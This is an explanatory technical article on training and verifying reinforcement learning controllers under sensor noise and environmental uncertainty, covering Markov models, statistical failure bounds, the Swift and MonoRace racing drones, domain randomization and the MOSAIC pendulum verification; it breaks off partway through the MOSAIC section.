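# Training and Verifying Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Changing Environments with Unreliable Sensors

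## How chance enters the model of a controller

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. The controller, also called a policy, is the rule that turns what the machine senses into what it does. A designer defines a reward, a number that goes up when the machine does well and down when it does badly. A training program then runs the machine through many attempts, usually in simulation, and adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. The controller is now usually a neural network, a large formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Reading those numbers gives hardly any idea of how the machine will behave in a particular situation, such as on a wet floor.

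Reinforcement learning became well known through computer games, but according to *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), it was originally meant for building controllers for physical machines. On such machines, a wheel can slip, a sensor can read five centimetres too far, or a motor can fail to turn. Designers therefore describe the machine and its surroundings with probabilities. They use this description to train the controller and then to work out how likely the finished machine is to do harm, although a description that works well for training can be poor for judging safety.

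### The closed loop in three equations

Take a small wheeled robot that carries parcels along a raised loading platform, with a wall on one side and a one-metre drop on the other. Several times a second a range sensor measures the distance to the edge, the controller picks a steering command, and the wheels turn. Three equations describe this:

next state = f(state, action, disturbance)

observation = g(state, sensor noise)

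action = policy(observation)

The state is the true condition of the system, here the robot's distance from the edge, its direction and its speed. The observation is the sensors' measurement of the state, for instance 42 centimetres when the true distance is 40. The function f describes the physics, and g describes the sensor. The controller, actuators (here the motors and wheels), surroundings and sensors form a closed loop because each action changes the state and the new state produces the next observation.

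Randomness enters the model at several points. The surroundings cause disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a worker bumping into the robot. The sensor adds noise. The actuators may carry out a command late, twice or not at all, and a modeller can either treat this as part of the disturbance or add a step between the policy and f. Bacci and Parker add the step in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They model the controller, the surroundings and the faults separately, and their fault model gives a probability to each way the actuators might handle a command. Finally, the designer does not know some quantities inside f and g exactly, such as the grip of the tyres or the weight of the parcel, and some of these change over time, as grip does when tyres wear.

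*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) instead uses a single disturbance term for modelling errors, outside pushes, sensor noise and actuator faults, and keeps f deterministic. This is simple, and it loses nothing as long as the modeller considers the disturbances as a whole sequence rather than one at a time. Glare that spoils one reading will probably spoil the next. If the model draws independent noise at every step, errors largely cancel over a second or two, and the simulated robot stays on a platform that the real one would roll off.

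### Chance and ignorance

Suppose the range readings scatter by a few centimetres. No amount of data will make the next reading exact. The designer may also not know whether the typical scatter is two centimetres or five, but could find out by checking a few hundred readings against a tape measure. The scatter is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and the missing knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. Here we call them "chance" and "ignorance".

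Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, use a car to explain the difference between chance and ignorance. If the car is accelerated several times with the same force, the speed it reaches will vary slightly by chance. Its mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, and better weighing would reduce this ignorance. They concede that the border is a little blurred, because what counts as realistically impossible to find out "may boil down to a philosophical debate". They are firmer that if nothing indicates which masses are more likely, there is no logical justification for assigning probabilities to them.

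Whether a random quantity is drawn once or redrawn at every step changes what a failure probability means. Suppose one robot in ten has slick tyres and always slides off the platform, and the other nine never do. The failure probability averaged over the fleet is 10 per cent, but for the robot with slick tyres it is 100 per cent on every run. A model that redraws the condition of the tyres at each step gets both figures wrong.

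Badings (2025), a doctoral thesis on such models, treats unknown parameters in two ways. The analyst either knows only a set of possible values and guards against the worst of them, or has a probability distribution over the values. Domain randomization, which trains a controller in many simulated worlds with randomly drawn friction or mass, also relies on a distribution, whether or not anyone has measured it. Drift makes both treatments harder because measurements reduce uncertainty about a parameter, such as tyre friction, only while it stays roughly constant.

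### Four Markov models

To do calculations, analysts usually replace the equations with a list of states and a table of probabilities. A crude list for the platform robot has three states: centre, near the edge, and fallen.

A **Markov chain** is a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. For example, a robot in the centre might stay there with probability 0.9 and drift near the edge with probability 0.1. From near the edge, it might return to the centre with probability 0.95, stay where it is with probability 0.04, and fall with probability 0.01. If a worn wheel made the robot drift more often, past drifts would help predict the next one, so the robot's position would no longer be enough and the state would have to include the wear.

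A **Markov decision process**, or MDP, is a Markov chain with choices. In each condition the robot might drive fast or slowly, and each speed has its own row of probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines a Markov chain as an MDP with one available action per state, and shows that fixing a policy turns an MDP back into a Markov chain. Training therefore works on the MDP, where the speed has yet to be chosen, and a safety analysis can work on the Markov chain that results once training has fixed the policy. Analysts also use choices to represent whatever they cannot determine, and then calculate with the most dangerous option.

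In a **partially observable MDP**, or POMDP, the controller receives observations instead of the state. The robot's sensor might report "near the edge" 95 per cent of the time when the robot is near the edge and 2 per cent of the time when it is in the centre. A controller can combine past readings into a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. Finding the best controller for a POMDP is in general undecidable.

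An **interval MDP** has ranges in place of exact probabilities. If the designer knows only that the chance of falling from near the edge is between 0.005 and 0.02, the table holds that range. The probabilities in a row must still add up to one, so the ranges limit each other. Badings and colleagues give an example with two outcomes, where the first has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. The first probability must be at least 0.6, because the second is at most 0.4.

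Ranges show the uncertainty in probabilities estimated from data, but they have a drawback, which Suilen and colleagues discuss at length. Each range is treated independently, so the worst case may combine values that never occur together. For example, a heavy parcel could make the robot drift less often but fall more readily near the edge. With separate ranges, the analyst guards against a parcel that is light in the centre of the platform and heavy at its edge. The result is conservative, meaning that it can overstate the danger but cannot understate it as long as the ranges are right. The analyst must also decide whether the unknown values stay fixed during a run or may change from step to step. Either assumption is defensible for worn tyres.

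### What training maximises and what verification computes

During training, the controller receives a reward r(t) at each step t. The return of a run is the sum r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …, where the discount γ is at most one, and a value below one makes later rewards count for less. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the runs that chance might produce.

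A controller can have a high expected return and still fail disastrously in some runs. Suppose the platform robot can take a shortcut along the edge or a slower detour by the wall. The shortcut earns 200 points, except that in one run out of ten the robot goes over the edge and earns nothing, so its expected return is 180. The detour always earns 175. A training program that maximises expected return will correctly choose the shortcut by that measure, and lose the robot in a tenth of its runs. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) call a model unsafe for a similar reason, because its average error can be low while its worst losses are still very large and too frequent.

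In this case, an extra penalty of a little over 50 points per crash would close the 5-point gap and put the detour ahead. If the shortcut instead led to a crash once in 100,000 runs, closing the same gap would take an extra penalty of more than 500,000 points, and crashes would be so rare in training that the program would have almost nothing to learn from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the reasons why safety is more than another reward term, since a violation can be rare and catastrophic and may not fit a smooth penalty.

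A controller can also be trained on other targets. One is conditional value-at-risk, the average over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent. *R2L* (2025) describes another, the probability that the return stays above a chosen level, which training tries to maximise. Both targets account better for rare bad runs, but they depend on the tail of the distribution, where data are scarcest. Löhr and colleagues warn that estimates tend to be wrong there.

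Verification starts from a different number, the failure probability. This is the probability that the closed loop reaches an unsafe state within a stated number of steps, k. Write F(s, k) for the failure probability from state s. Bacci and Parker compute it with a recursion:

F(s, k) = 1, if s is unsafe

F(s, k) = 0, if s is safe and k = 0

F(s, k) = the sum, over every possible next state s′, of P(s, s′) × F(s′, k − 1), in all other cases

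Here P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. The risk is 1 if the robot has fallen and 0 if it is still up when the steps run out. Otherwise, it is the average of the risks at the possible next states s′, weighted by P(s, s′).

A failure probability means little without the number of steps, k, that it covers. For the platform robot, the probability of falling within one step is 0 from the centre and 0.01 from near the edge. Within two steps from the centre, it is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, since the robot must first drift and then fall. The probability from the centre rises to 0.00194 within three steps, about 8.9 per cent within 100, and about 61 per cent within 1,000. At one step per second, 1,000 steps take less than seventeen minutes.

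The recursion also works when a probability is given as a range. If the chance of falling from near the edge is between 0.005 and 0.02, and the chance of returning to the centre changes so that the probabilities still sum to 1, the chance of falling within 100 steps is between about 4.6 and 17.1 per cent.

A real robot can stand at infinitely many distances from the edge, so nobody can run the recursion from each one. Bacci and Parker therefore ask two questions about sets of starting states: which states keep the failure probability below a chosen threshold, and what is the highest failure probability from any state in the set? To answer them, they group the states into finitely many regions, which gives a smaller model, called an abstraction, that stands in for the original.

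### One decision and a whole run

Much of the existing software for checking neural networks examines a single decision and does not take k into account. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call this step-wise verification and distinguish it from multi-step verification, which covers whole runs of the closed loop.

The survey's example of a step-wise check is a robot that steers by lidar, a laser range scanner. The network takes in the scan and the direction of the goal and scores "forward", "left" and "right", and the robot takes the action with the highest score. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the task is to prove that "forward" never scores highest for any scan that differs from the true one by no more than a fixed amount of noise. In the worst case, the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the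 network. But the check needs no model of the surroundings, and general-purpose tools for neural networks can do it, which is why the survey calls this kind of check the most mature part of the field.

Such a proof does not cover what happens after the decision. Suppose an analyst has shown that the platform robot always steers away from the drop when it is within 20 centimetres of the edge, even if the sensor is off by 5. The robot may still reach the 20-centimetre line so fast, and at such an angle, that steering away no longer helps. It then goes over the edge even though every decision passed the check. The decision that caused the fall came several steps earlier, at a distance where nobody thought a check necessary. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* describes the same difficulty for engineers who want to repair a faulty controller, since the decision that needs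 changing may come several steps before the visible violation, and changing it alters everything that follows.

Marzari and colleagues add that small errors compound. A policy's actions affect which states come later, so a controller that is robust at each step considered separately can still end up in an unsafe state over a long run. Conversely, one step towards the edge from the middle of the platform may break a step-wise rule but do no harm.

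In the multi-step version, the analyst must show that no run from any permitted starting state ever enters an unsafe state or, in the probabilistic version, bound the probability that one does. This requires f and g as well as the policy, so uncertainty about tyres and sensors matters again. The work also grows quickly, and tools that track every reachable state use approximations whose errors accumulate over the steps. Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step methods have no standard benchmarks yet, and their own speed comparison covers methods that examine only the network. They also leave open whether a guarantee should attach to the policy, to one closed loop, or to a whole set of possible surroundings, but a claim that a robot is safe requires a guarantee for at least the closed loop.

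### Three kinds of guarantee

Papers in this field use the word "guarantee" for results of quite different kinds.

One is a **proof for every error within a bound**. The analyst assumes, for example, that the sensor is never off by more than 5 centimetres and that no sideways push exceeds a certain strength. For each time step, a program then computes a set containing every state the robot could be in. If none of these sets reaches the drop, the robot cannot fall under those assumptions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes this method for neural network controllers. The method is attractive because it involves no probabilities. However, the sets are approximations that include states the robot cannot reach, so the proof can fail even when the robot is safe. The proof also does not cover an error of 6 centimetres. If 99.9 per cent of readings are within 5 centimetres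 of the true value and the sensor takes ten readings a second, an error outside the bound occurs about every hundred seconds.

Another is a **probability computed in a model**, such as the 8.9 per cent above. The arithmetic is exact, and large errors are no obstacle because the model can weight them by their probability. But the result is only as accurate about the robot as the table of probabilities used to compute it. If falls from near the edge are actually twice as common as in the table, the true 100-step figure is 17.1 per cent, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

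The remaining kind is a **statistical bound from trials**. Here nobody needs to know f or g. A tester runs the robot n times and counts the failures. Suppose there are none. If the true failure probability per run were p, and the runs were independent, the chance of n clean runs would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester rules out every p for which this chance falls below 5 per cent. The limit is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or, taking logarithms, where n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

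p ≈ 3/n

is an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence. Three hundred clean runs give a bound of about 1 per cent (the exact figure is 0.99). For ten runs the rule gives 30 per cent and the exact calculation 26, so the shortcut is a little rough for small n but errs on the cautious side. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written with surgeons in mind, takes this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against concluding from zero failures that a technique is safe.

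When failures are rare, the rule requires a very large number of trials. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of good driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its car crashes less than once per 100 million miles, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash. The same researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, trained a simulated humanoid to stand upright. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A 95 per cent chance of seeing even one fall would require about 330,000 test episodes, more than were used in training.

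They trained a second network to predict failures, using data from earlier, clumsier versions of the humanoid, and tested the situations where that network expected trouble. In the median case, finding a failure took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. They also estimated the failure rate, giving less weight to the situations they had oversampled, which keeps the estimate correct on average even if the predictions are poor. The reduction in episodes depends on the finished controller failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures, which isn't guaranteed. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove much. According to *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (2020), a survey of such methods, confidence grows with more sampling, but proving the absence of failures may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples.

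The 3/n bound also applies only to one fixed controller under one set of conditions. If the engineers retrain the controller after run 200, the count of runs restarts at zero. Runs on a dry platform in July don't give a bound for November, because the probabilities have changed. This is called distribution shift.

Some results combine a statistical bound with a computed probability. The analyst estimates the ranges of an interval MDP from trial data, then calculates the worst failure probability that those ranges allow. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation* (2025) gives a guarantee of this form, with two numbers: a confidence in the data behind the model, and a lower bound on the chance of a safe run if the data are representative. Both need to be quoted, because even with a 99 per cent chance of a safe run at 95 per cent confidence, the trial data may have been unrepresentative,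 and the 99 per cent figure would then be unsupported.

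## A racing drone trained on measured sensor errors

Swift is an autonomous racing drone whose controller was trained with reinforcement learning. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) report in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. To prepare it for racing, they measured the drone's sensor errors over about 50 seconds of real flight, built a random model of those errors, and trained the controller further with the model running. The platform robot's sensor noise, by contrast, was an invented figure.

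Human racers wear a headset that shows the view from their drone's camera. Swift used only its onboard camera, motion sensor and computer. Earlier autonomous drones had begun to reach the level of expert pilots, but they relied on motion capture, in which external cameras locate the drone almost exactly.

### From the camera to the propellers

Swift carries a camera and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation. A program combines their readings 100 times a second to estimate the drone's position, velocity and orientation. Because the program adds up small movements, small errors also add up and the estimate drifts. At racing speed, motion blur makes the drift much worse.

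The gates help to correct this drift. A neural network finds their corners in the image, and a second program uses a map of the track to calculate the drone's position from where the corners appear. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining measurements according to how reliable each one is, then estimates the drift and subtracts it. To judge how reliable a gate sighting is, the program repeats the position calculation with 20 slightly shifted versions of the corners and measures how much the results vary.

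The policy is a small network with two layers of 128 nodes. It receives 31 numbers: 15 for the estimated state, 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners relative to the drone, and 4 for the previous command. It outputs the total thrust and the desired rotation rate around each of three axes, which an ordinary flight controller converts into motor commands. Strictly speaking, the task is a POMDP, because the policy never receives the true state. But the network's only memory is its previous command, so it cannot use past readings to determine how far the estimate has drifted.

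### Simulation, three flights, more simulation

The team began with a simulator that covered the propellers, air resistance, battery voltage and flight controller. The reward at each step was

r(t) = progress + view + smoothness − crash

The progress term is the reduction in distance to the next gate since the last step, multiplied by a constant. The view term rewards the drone for pointing its camera at that gate, because the position estimate is better when the gate is in the picture. The smoothness term discourages abrupt commands. If the drone hits a gate or leaves the permitted space, it loses 5 points and the attempt ends, so it can't earn any more reward for progress. With 100 simulated drones flying in parallel, training took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation.

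The first policy then flew the real drone, with motion capture supplying the state, while the team recorded the onboard estimator's output. Subtracting the motion-capture position from the estimated position gives the sensor error at each moment. The difference between the measured and simulated acceleration gives the error in the simulated physics. All the data came from three full flights.

Kaufmann and colleagues found the sensor errors to be random and the physics errors largely deterministic, and they modelled them accordingly. For the sensor errors they used Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves. Each of nine processes describes one component of the error in position, velocity or orientation as a function of the drone's true state. The basic assumption is that similar states have similar errors. In one dimension, and leaving out a small noise term,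 the correlation between the errors at two states a distance d apart is

exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is a length fitted to the data. At a distance of ℓ the correlation is 61 per cent, and at 3ℓ about 1 per cent.

One random draw from such a process is a complete error curve. If the curve puts the simulated drone's estimated position 20 centimetres too far left at the start of a turn, the estimate will still be roughly 20 centimetres too far left a moment later. Errors caused by glare persist in the same way. The fitted curves also spread out more widely in states with few measurements, so a draw reflects both random error and uncertainty from limited data.

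To correct for physics errors, the simulator found the five moments most similar to the current one among 800 to 1,000 recorded moments and averaged their corrections. The same state and thrust always gave the same correction. The team did not randomly vary the drone's mass, drag or motors.

Training continued for another 20 million steps with both error models switched on. The resulting policy flew without motion capture. When the team repeated the procedure with data from this second policy, the lap time in simulation changed by 0.02 seconds and the distance from the gate centres by 9 centimetres. The team considered both changes negligible.

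Fifty seconds is enough to record errors that occur on every lap, but it will usually miss rare ones. If the estimator failed badly once every ten minutes on average, the chance of recording no such failure in 50 seconds would be about 92 per cent. A model fitted to that recording would then be unlikely to reproduce the failure.

### The races and the simulated comparisons

Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. After the human pilots had practised there for a week, Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its best race time was half a second faster than the best human time. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, against about 220 for an expert pilot, and the pilots were also at a disadvantage because they could not feel their drones accelerate. Their cameras, however, delivered four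 times as many pictures per second as Swift's.

Swift lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate, and two because it was slower. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down, but Swift received no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time. Kaufmann and colleagues remark that this may be too risky when it is ahead and too cautious when it is behind. The reward for progress and the 5-point penalty for crashing had fixed Swift's trade-off between speed and crash risk before the race began.

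To find out what the measured errors contributed, the team compared Swift in simulation with three other controllers: a network trained in a simple simulator with perfect sensing, a network trained the same way but with randomly varied physics and observations, and a controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. With simple physics and perfect sensing, all four finished, and the precomputed path was the fastest. With realistic aerodynamics, realistic sensor errors or both, Swift still finished and was only slightly slower, while none of the other three completed a lap.

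That comparison favored Swift, because the sensor errors in the test came from the same fitted model that Swift had trained on. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledged that this was not entirely fair and gave the other controllers the model's predictions too. All of them improved, but only Swift reliably completed the track. Only Swift had also trained with the uncertainty around those predictions, which suggests that the spread of the errors mattered as well as their typical size. The controllers differed in other ways, though, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the spread.

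The team reported that Swift could not recover from a crash, whereas a human pilot can keep flying if the drone still works. Swift's perception also relied on the track looking the same as in the training data, so a change in lighting could make it fail. To address this, the team proposed collecting gate images and sensor errors under more varied conditions. The error model is similarly limited, as the team describes it as dependent on the environment, drone, track and sensors.

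### Training in many random worlds

Domain randomization needs only a range for each uncertain quantity, not recorded errors. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with unrealistic random textures. The network then located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They hoped that with enough variety in the simulator, reality would look like one more variation. For a drone, the designer might draw a new mass, drag and motor strength from their ranges at the start of each training run.

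Training then selects for the best average performance over these worlds, but a policy with a good average can still perform badly in one of them. For example, with twenty equally likely worlds, policy A might never fail in nineteen and fail in 20 per cent of runs in the twentieth. Its average failure rate would be 1 per cent, lower than that of a policy B that fails in 2 per cent of runs in every world.

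| | In 19 of 20 worlds | In the twentieth | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0% | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Policy B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Average-case training selects A, whose average is 0.05 × 20 per cent, or 1 per cent. Worst-case training selects B because it compares the policies by their results in their worst worlds. The average depends on how often the designer draws the bad world. If that world made up more than 10 per cent of the draws, A's average would exceed B's 2 per cent, and both methods would select B. Designers often draw uniformly from a range because they have no better information, and the choice between A and B then depends on a frequency that nobody has measured.

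Policy A is safer than policy B for most customers but much riskier for a few. Suppose each customer's hall stays the same for 100 flights. With B, every customer has an 87 per cent chance of at least one failure. With A, 95 per cent of customers never have a failure, and the other 5 per cent almost certainly have several. A company that can recognise the bad halls in advance should use A and avoid those halls. If it can't, and a failure could injure someone, A is hard to defend because those few customers face a one-in-five risk of failure on each flight.

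Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out how much the average can hide. They treat the simulator as a set of MDPs, one for each combination of parameter values, and assume that one of them is the real world. Before each run the simulator draws an MDP at random, and the controller is not told which. They define

gap = best possible return in the real world − return of the trained policy in the real world

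Much of their theory rests on a short argument. Suppose there are M equally likely worlds, and some policy falls short of the best possible return by at most C in each. Its average shortfall is then at most C. If training succeeds perfectly, domain randomization finds the policy with the smallest average shortfall, so that policy's average is also at most C. Its shortfalls across the M worlds therefore add up to at most M × C, and since none of them is negative, its shortfall in any single world is at most M × C.

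In the example, if each failure loses one point and every world has a perfect policy, Policy B shows that C is at most 0.02. With twenty worlds, the average-case winner can lose at most 0.4 points per run in any one world, a failure rate of 40 per cent. Policy A is well within this bound because it fails 20 per cent of the time in its bad world. The bound is correct, but a limit of 40 per cent is too high to serve as a safety guarantee.

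The results look better for long runs. If a run has H steps and each earns at most one point, the gap can be at most H. Chen and colleagues prove that for a finite set of worlds the gap grows only about as fast as the square root of H. A run 100 times as long may lose about ten times as many points, so the loss per step falls to a tenth. The gap grows even more slowly when the worlds differ clearly from one another. They also prove that in general no policy can improve on square-root growth.

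To achieve this, the policy needs memory so that it can gather evidence during the run about which world it is in, such as how strongly the drone responds to thrust, and adjust. Swift's network could not do this, so a controller like it would miss most of the theorem's benefit.

The proofs also need three assumptions. First, the real world must be among the simulated ones. Second, if there are infinitely many simulated worlds, as with a continuous range of masses, the simulator must have a reasonable chance of drawing one close to reality. Third, the machine must be able to get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. Chen and colleagues motivate this last condition with the example of a mechanical arm, which can always move back to where it was. They show that without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate.

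The last assumption is a problem for safety. A controller will make mistakes while it is still learning which environment it is in, and the theory depends on its being able to recover from them later. A drone that hits a gate at 80 kilometres an hour usually can't recover. The theorem is therefore encouraging about average performance over long runs, but it is of little use for judging the risk of rare crashes.

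### Racing drones in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 a newer drone, MonoRace from Delft University of Technology, won an Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League competition that banned motion capture and allowed each drone only one forward-facing camera and an IMU. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) gives its top speed as 28.23 metres a second, or about 102 kilometres an hour, compared with 22 metres a second for Swift on a smaller track. The drone also beat three human champions in a knockout tournament, although the results list no finishing time for either drone in the final. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a system that reached 43.2 kilometres an hour in the main time trial of the same competition.

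The Delft team took almost the opposite approach to Kaufmann and colleagues. In training, they varied the drone's physics widely, by 40 or 50 per cent for most of their controllers, and assumed perfect sensing. Team member Guido de Croon told Live Science, for *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, that the training did not simulate vision at all because a separate program gives the controller an estimated state. The network had three layers of 64 nodes, making it even smaller than Swift's, and sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second.

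Training with varied physics helped the drone complete its fastest lap even though the measured forces and motor speeds differed from the simulator's standard values by up to 30 per cent and sometimes more. Domain randomization failed in Kaufmann's simulations, but the two results are compatible because the controller there had to cope with Swift's sensor errors, while the Delft team put much of its work into improving the estimate.

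Bahnam and colleagues also flew each controller 100 times in simulation with the physics varied by 30 per cent. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates did not. Each controller succeeded in about 90 per cent of its simulated flights, but M17 crashed in two of its seven real flights because the accelerometer reached its limit of 16 times the force of gravity and began to give wildly wrong readings. The simulator did not include this kind of error, so more simulated flights could not have revealed it.

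The team fixed the fault by changing the estimator rather than the controller. The estimator now used the predicted acceleration whenever the measured value differed from it by more than 22 metres per second squared. Several other checks discarded implausible gate sightings, which helped when a bent camera cable began to corrupt the images. The drone once completed the track with half its images corrupted. When 75 per cent were corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed one gate and crashed into the next.

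Other groups have tried to avoid using motion capture or a separate estimator. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) beat professional pilots in a hall with measuring equipment and was competitive with a champion in one without it. *SkyDreamer* (2025) uses a single learned system to turn image data into commands, which removes the estimator whose errors Kaufmann and colleagues had to model. According to the paper, no such system had yet combined champion-level flight with full transfer from simulation and all computing on board.

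At the next Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026, a drone from the local Technology Innovation Institute flew the fastest autonomous lap, in 12.032 seconds, according to the organisers' press release on ITWeb, *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). But a human, MinChan Kim, won the final against an autonomous drone. Each had won four races when the drone hit a gate in the ninth, according to Khaleej Times' Arabic report, *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told the newspaper that Kim could recover from a crash but their drone could not, and that lighting absent from the training could affect the camera. Kaufmann and colleagues had listed both weaknesses in 2023.

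### Preparing for the worst reading

Swift trained with sensor errors drawn from a probability distribution. A designer can also assume that each reading is wrong in the most harmful way possible, within a fixed limit. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call the resulting model a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An imaginary opponent, the adversary, replaces the true state s by a false one, v(s), which must lie in a permitted set around s, for instance within 5 centimetres. The policy acts on the false state, while the machine moves on from the true one:

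action = policy(v(s))

next state = f(s, action, disturbance)

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return against the most harmful permitted v. The adversary changes only the observation, whereas the worst case in an interval MDP is taken over the transition probabilities.

The assumption about errors can greatly change how often a dangerous sequence of them occurs in training. Suppose a drone hits a gate only if twenty position readings in a row are too far to the left. Swift's estimator delivers twenty readings in a fifth of a second. If each error were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, this would happen in about one in a million sets of twenty readings, so it would almost never occur in training. With the persistent errors of a Gaussian process, twenty errors on the same side are common, and an adversary would produce them whenever they would do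 harm.

Zhang and colleagues found that attacking the controller at every training step, as engineers do to make image classifiers robust, works poorly for many reinforcement learning tasks. They instead added a training penalty that grows when a small permitted change in the observation would greatly change the action. Controllers trained with this penalty withstood strong attacks much better, and in several tasks they also performed better without any attack. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), trains the controller against a second network, which is trained by reinforcement learning to act as the adversary. This adversary can mislead the controller now to cause a crash several steps later.

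Worst-case training needs no probabilities, which helps when nobody has data on rare errors. But the designer has to choose a limit on the errors, which is difficult for a racing drone. A limit of 5 centimetres would leave out the drift that Kaufmann and colleagues recorded in fast flight. A limit wide enough to include a saturated accelerometer would let the adversary place the drone almost anywhere, and the safest response would be to fly very slowly or not at all. Training on fitted errors suits disturbances that occur on every lap. For rare ones, the Delft team's method of detecting and replacing implausible readings seems more promising than either kind of training, although it works only for faults somebody has thought of.

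### What the crash counts allow

No one has calculated a failure probability for any of these drones, so their reliability can only be estimated from a small number of flights. Swift lost eight of its 25 races (32 per cent) through collisions. If the races were independent, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate would run from about 15 to a little over 50 per cent. Half of the collisions involved the opponent, so the rate would presumably be lower if Swift flew alone.

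Bahnam and colleagues report that the success rate of M17, the Delft controller with the accelerometer problem, rose from 50 per cent (two of four flights) before the repair to 100 per cent (three of three) after it. A drone that crashed in 63 per cent of its flights would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing three in a row. The team's replay of recordings from the earlier crashes is stronger evidence for the repair, because the corrected estimator followed the drone's real path into the gate. Their most reliable controller, M23, completed 38 of 43 flights (88.4 per cent). The team attributes most of the five failures to development work or hardware, which is useful for improving the drone, but hardware could also fail on a customer's drone.

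Successful flights show that a controller trained in simulation can fly a real drone at the limit of its abilities. They can also support the 3/n bound, but only for the same drone in the same hall. If a tester picks one of the twenty worlds from the earlier example at random and flies policy A there 1,000 times, the tester has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no crashes, even though policy A crashes on one flight in five in the twentieth world.

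## Pendulum and cart-pole controllers with random command faults

If a machine is simple enough, a computer can calculate an upper bound on its failure probability. In 2020, Bacci and Parker did this for two simulated test problems with their method, MOSAIC. One is a pendulum, a pole that pivots around one end and has to stay upright. The other is a cart-pole, a cart that moves left and right to balance a pole on top of it. In both problems, failure means that the trained controller lets the pole fall within a given number of steps.

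All the randomness in the model comes from the actuators. The controller receives the true state, and the physics is deterministic and known, but the motor carries out each command twice with probability 0.2. Both pushes happen within one time step, so the controller can't react between them. In the doctoral thesis that includes MOSAIC, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Bacci (2021) considers this a reasonable model of an old, malfunctioning actuator.

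The same faults occurred during training, so the controllers could learn to account for double pushes. Each controller was a network with three layers of 64 units, trained for 6,000 attempts of up to 1,000 steps.

In the model, one fault doesn't make the next more likely, so the motor doubles seven commands in a row only about once in 78,000 tries. A worn motor that sticks for a second at a time would produce such runs far more often. An analyst could include this by adding a variable to the state for whether the motor is sticking, which would add only a modest amount of computation because the variable has just two values.

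### One starting state and a whole region

Suppose the pendulum starts at one known angle and velocity. The network picks a command and the motor carries it out once or twice, which leads to two possible next states. Each of these leads to two more, so after seven steps there are at most 2⁷ = 128 fault sequences. A sequence with j doubled commands has probability

0.2ʲ × 0.8⁷⁻ʲ

A program can follow all 128 sequences and add up the probabilities of those in which the pole falls. For example, if the pole fell whenever the motor doubled at least four of the seven commands, the failure probability would be 3.3 per cent. The calculation takes almost no time, and the result is exact for the model.

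A pendulum won't always start at the same angle, so Bacci and Parker wanted bounds for whole ranges of angles and velocities. Checking a fine grid of starting states doesn't prove anything about the states in between, because the network may switch from "left" to "right" between two neighbouring grid points.

A grid also becomes very large. A range 0.1 wide contains 101 values if the program rounds to three decimal places. The pendulum has two variables, angle and angular velocity, which gives about 10,000 combinations. The cart-pole adds the cart's position and speed, and its four variables give about 104 million. For comparison with MOSAIC, Bacci tried listing every state to three decimal places and stopped at six time steps because longer runs took more than five hours.

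### From boxes to an upper bound

MOSAIC analyzes boxes of states rather than single states. For the pendulum, a box might contain every state with an angle from 0 to 2 degrees and a velocity from 0 to 2 degrees per step. The program covers the starting region with boxes and works out which states the system can reach from each one.

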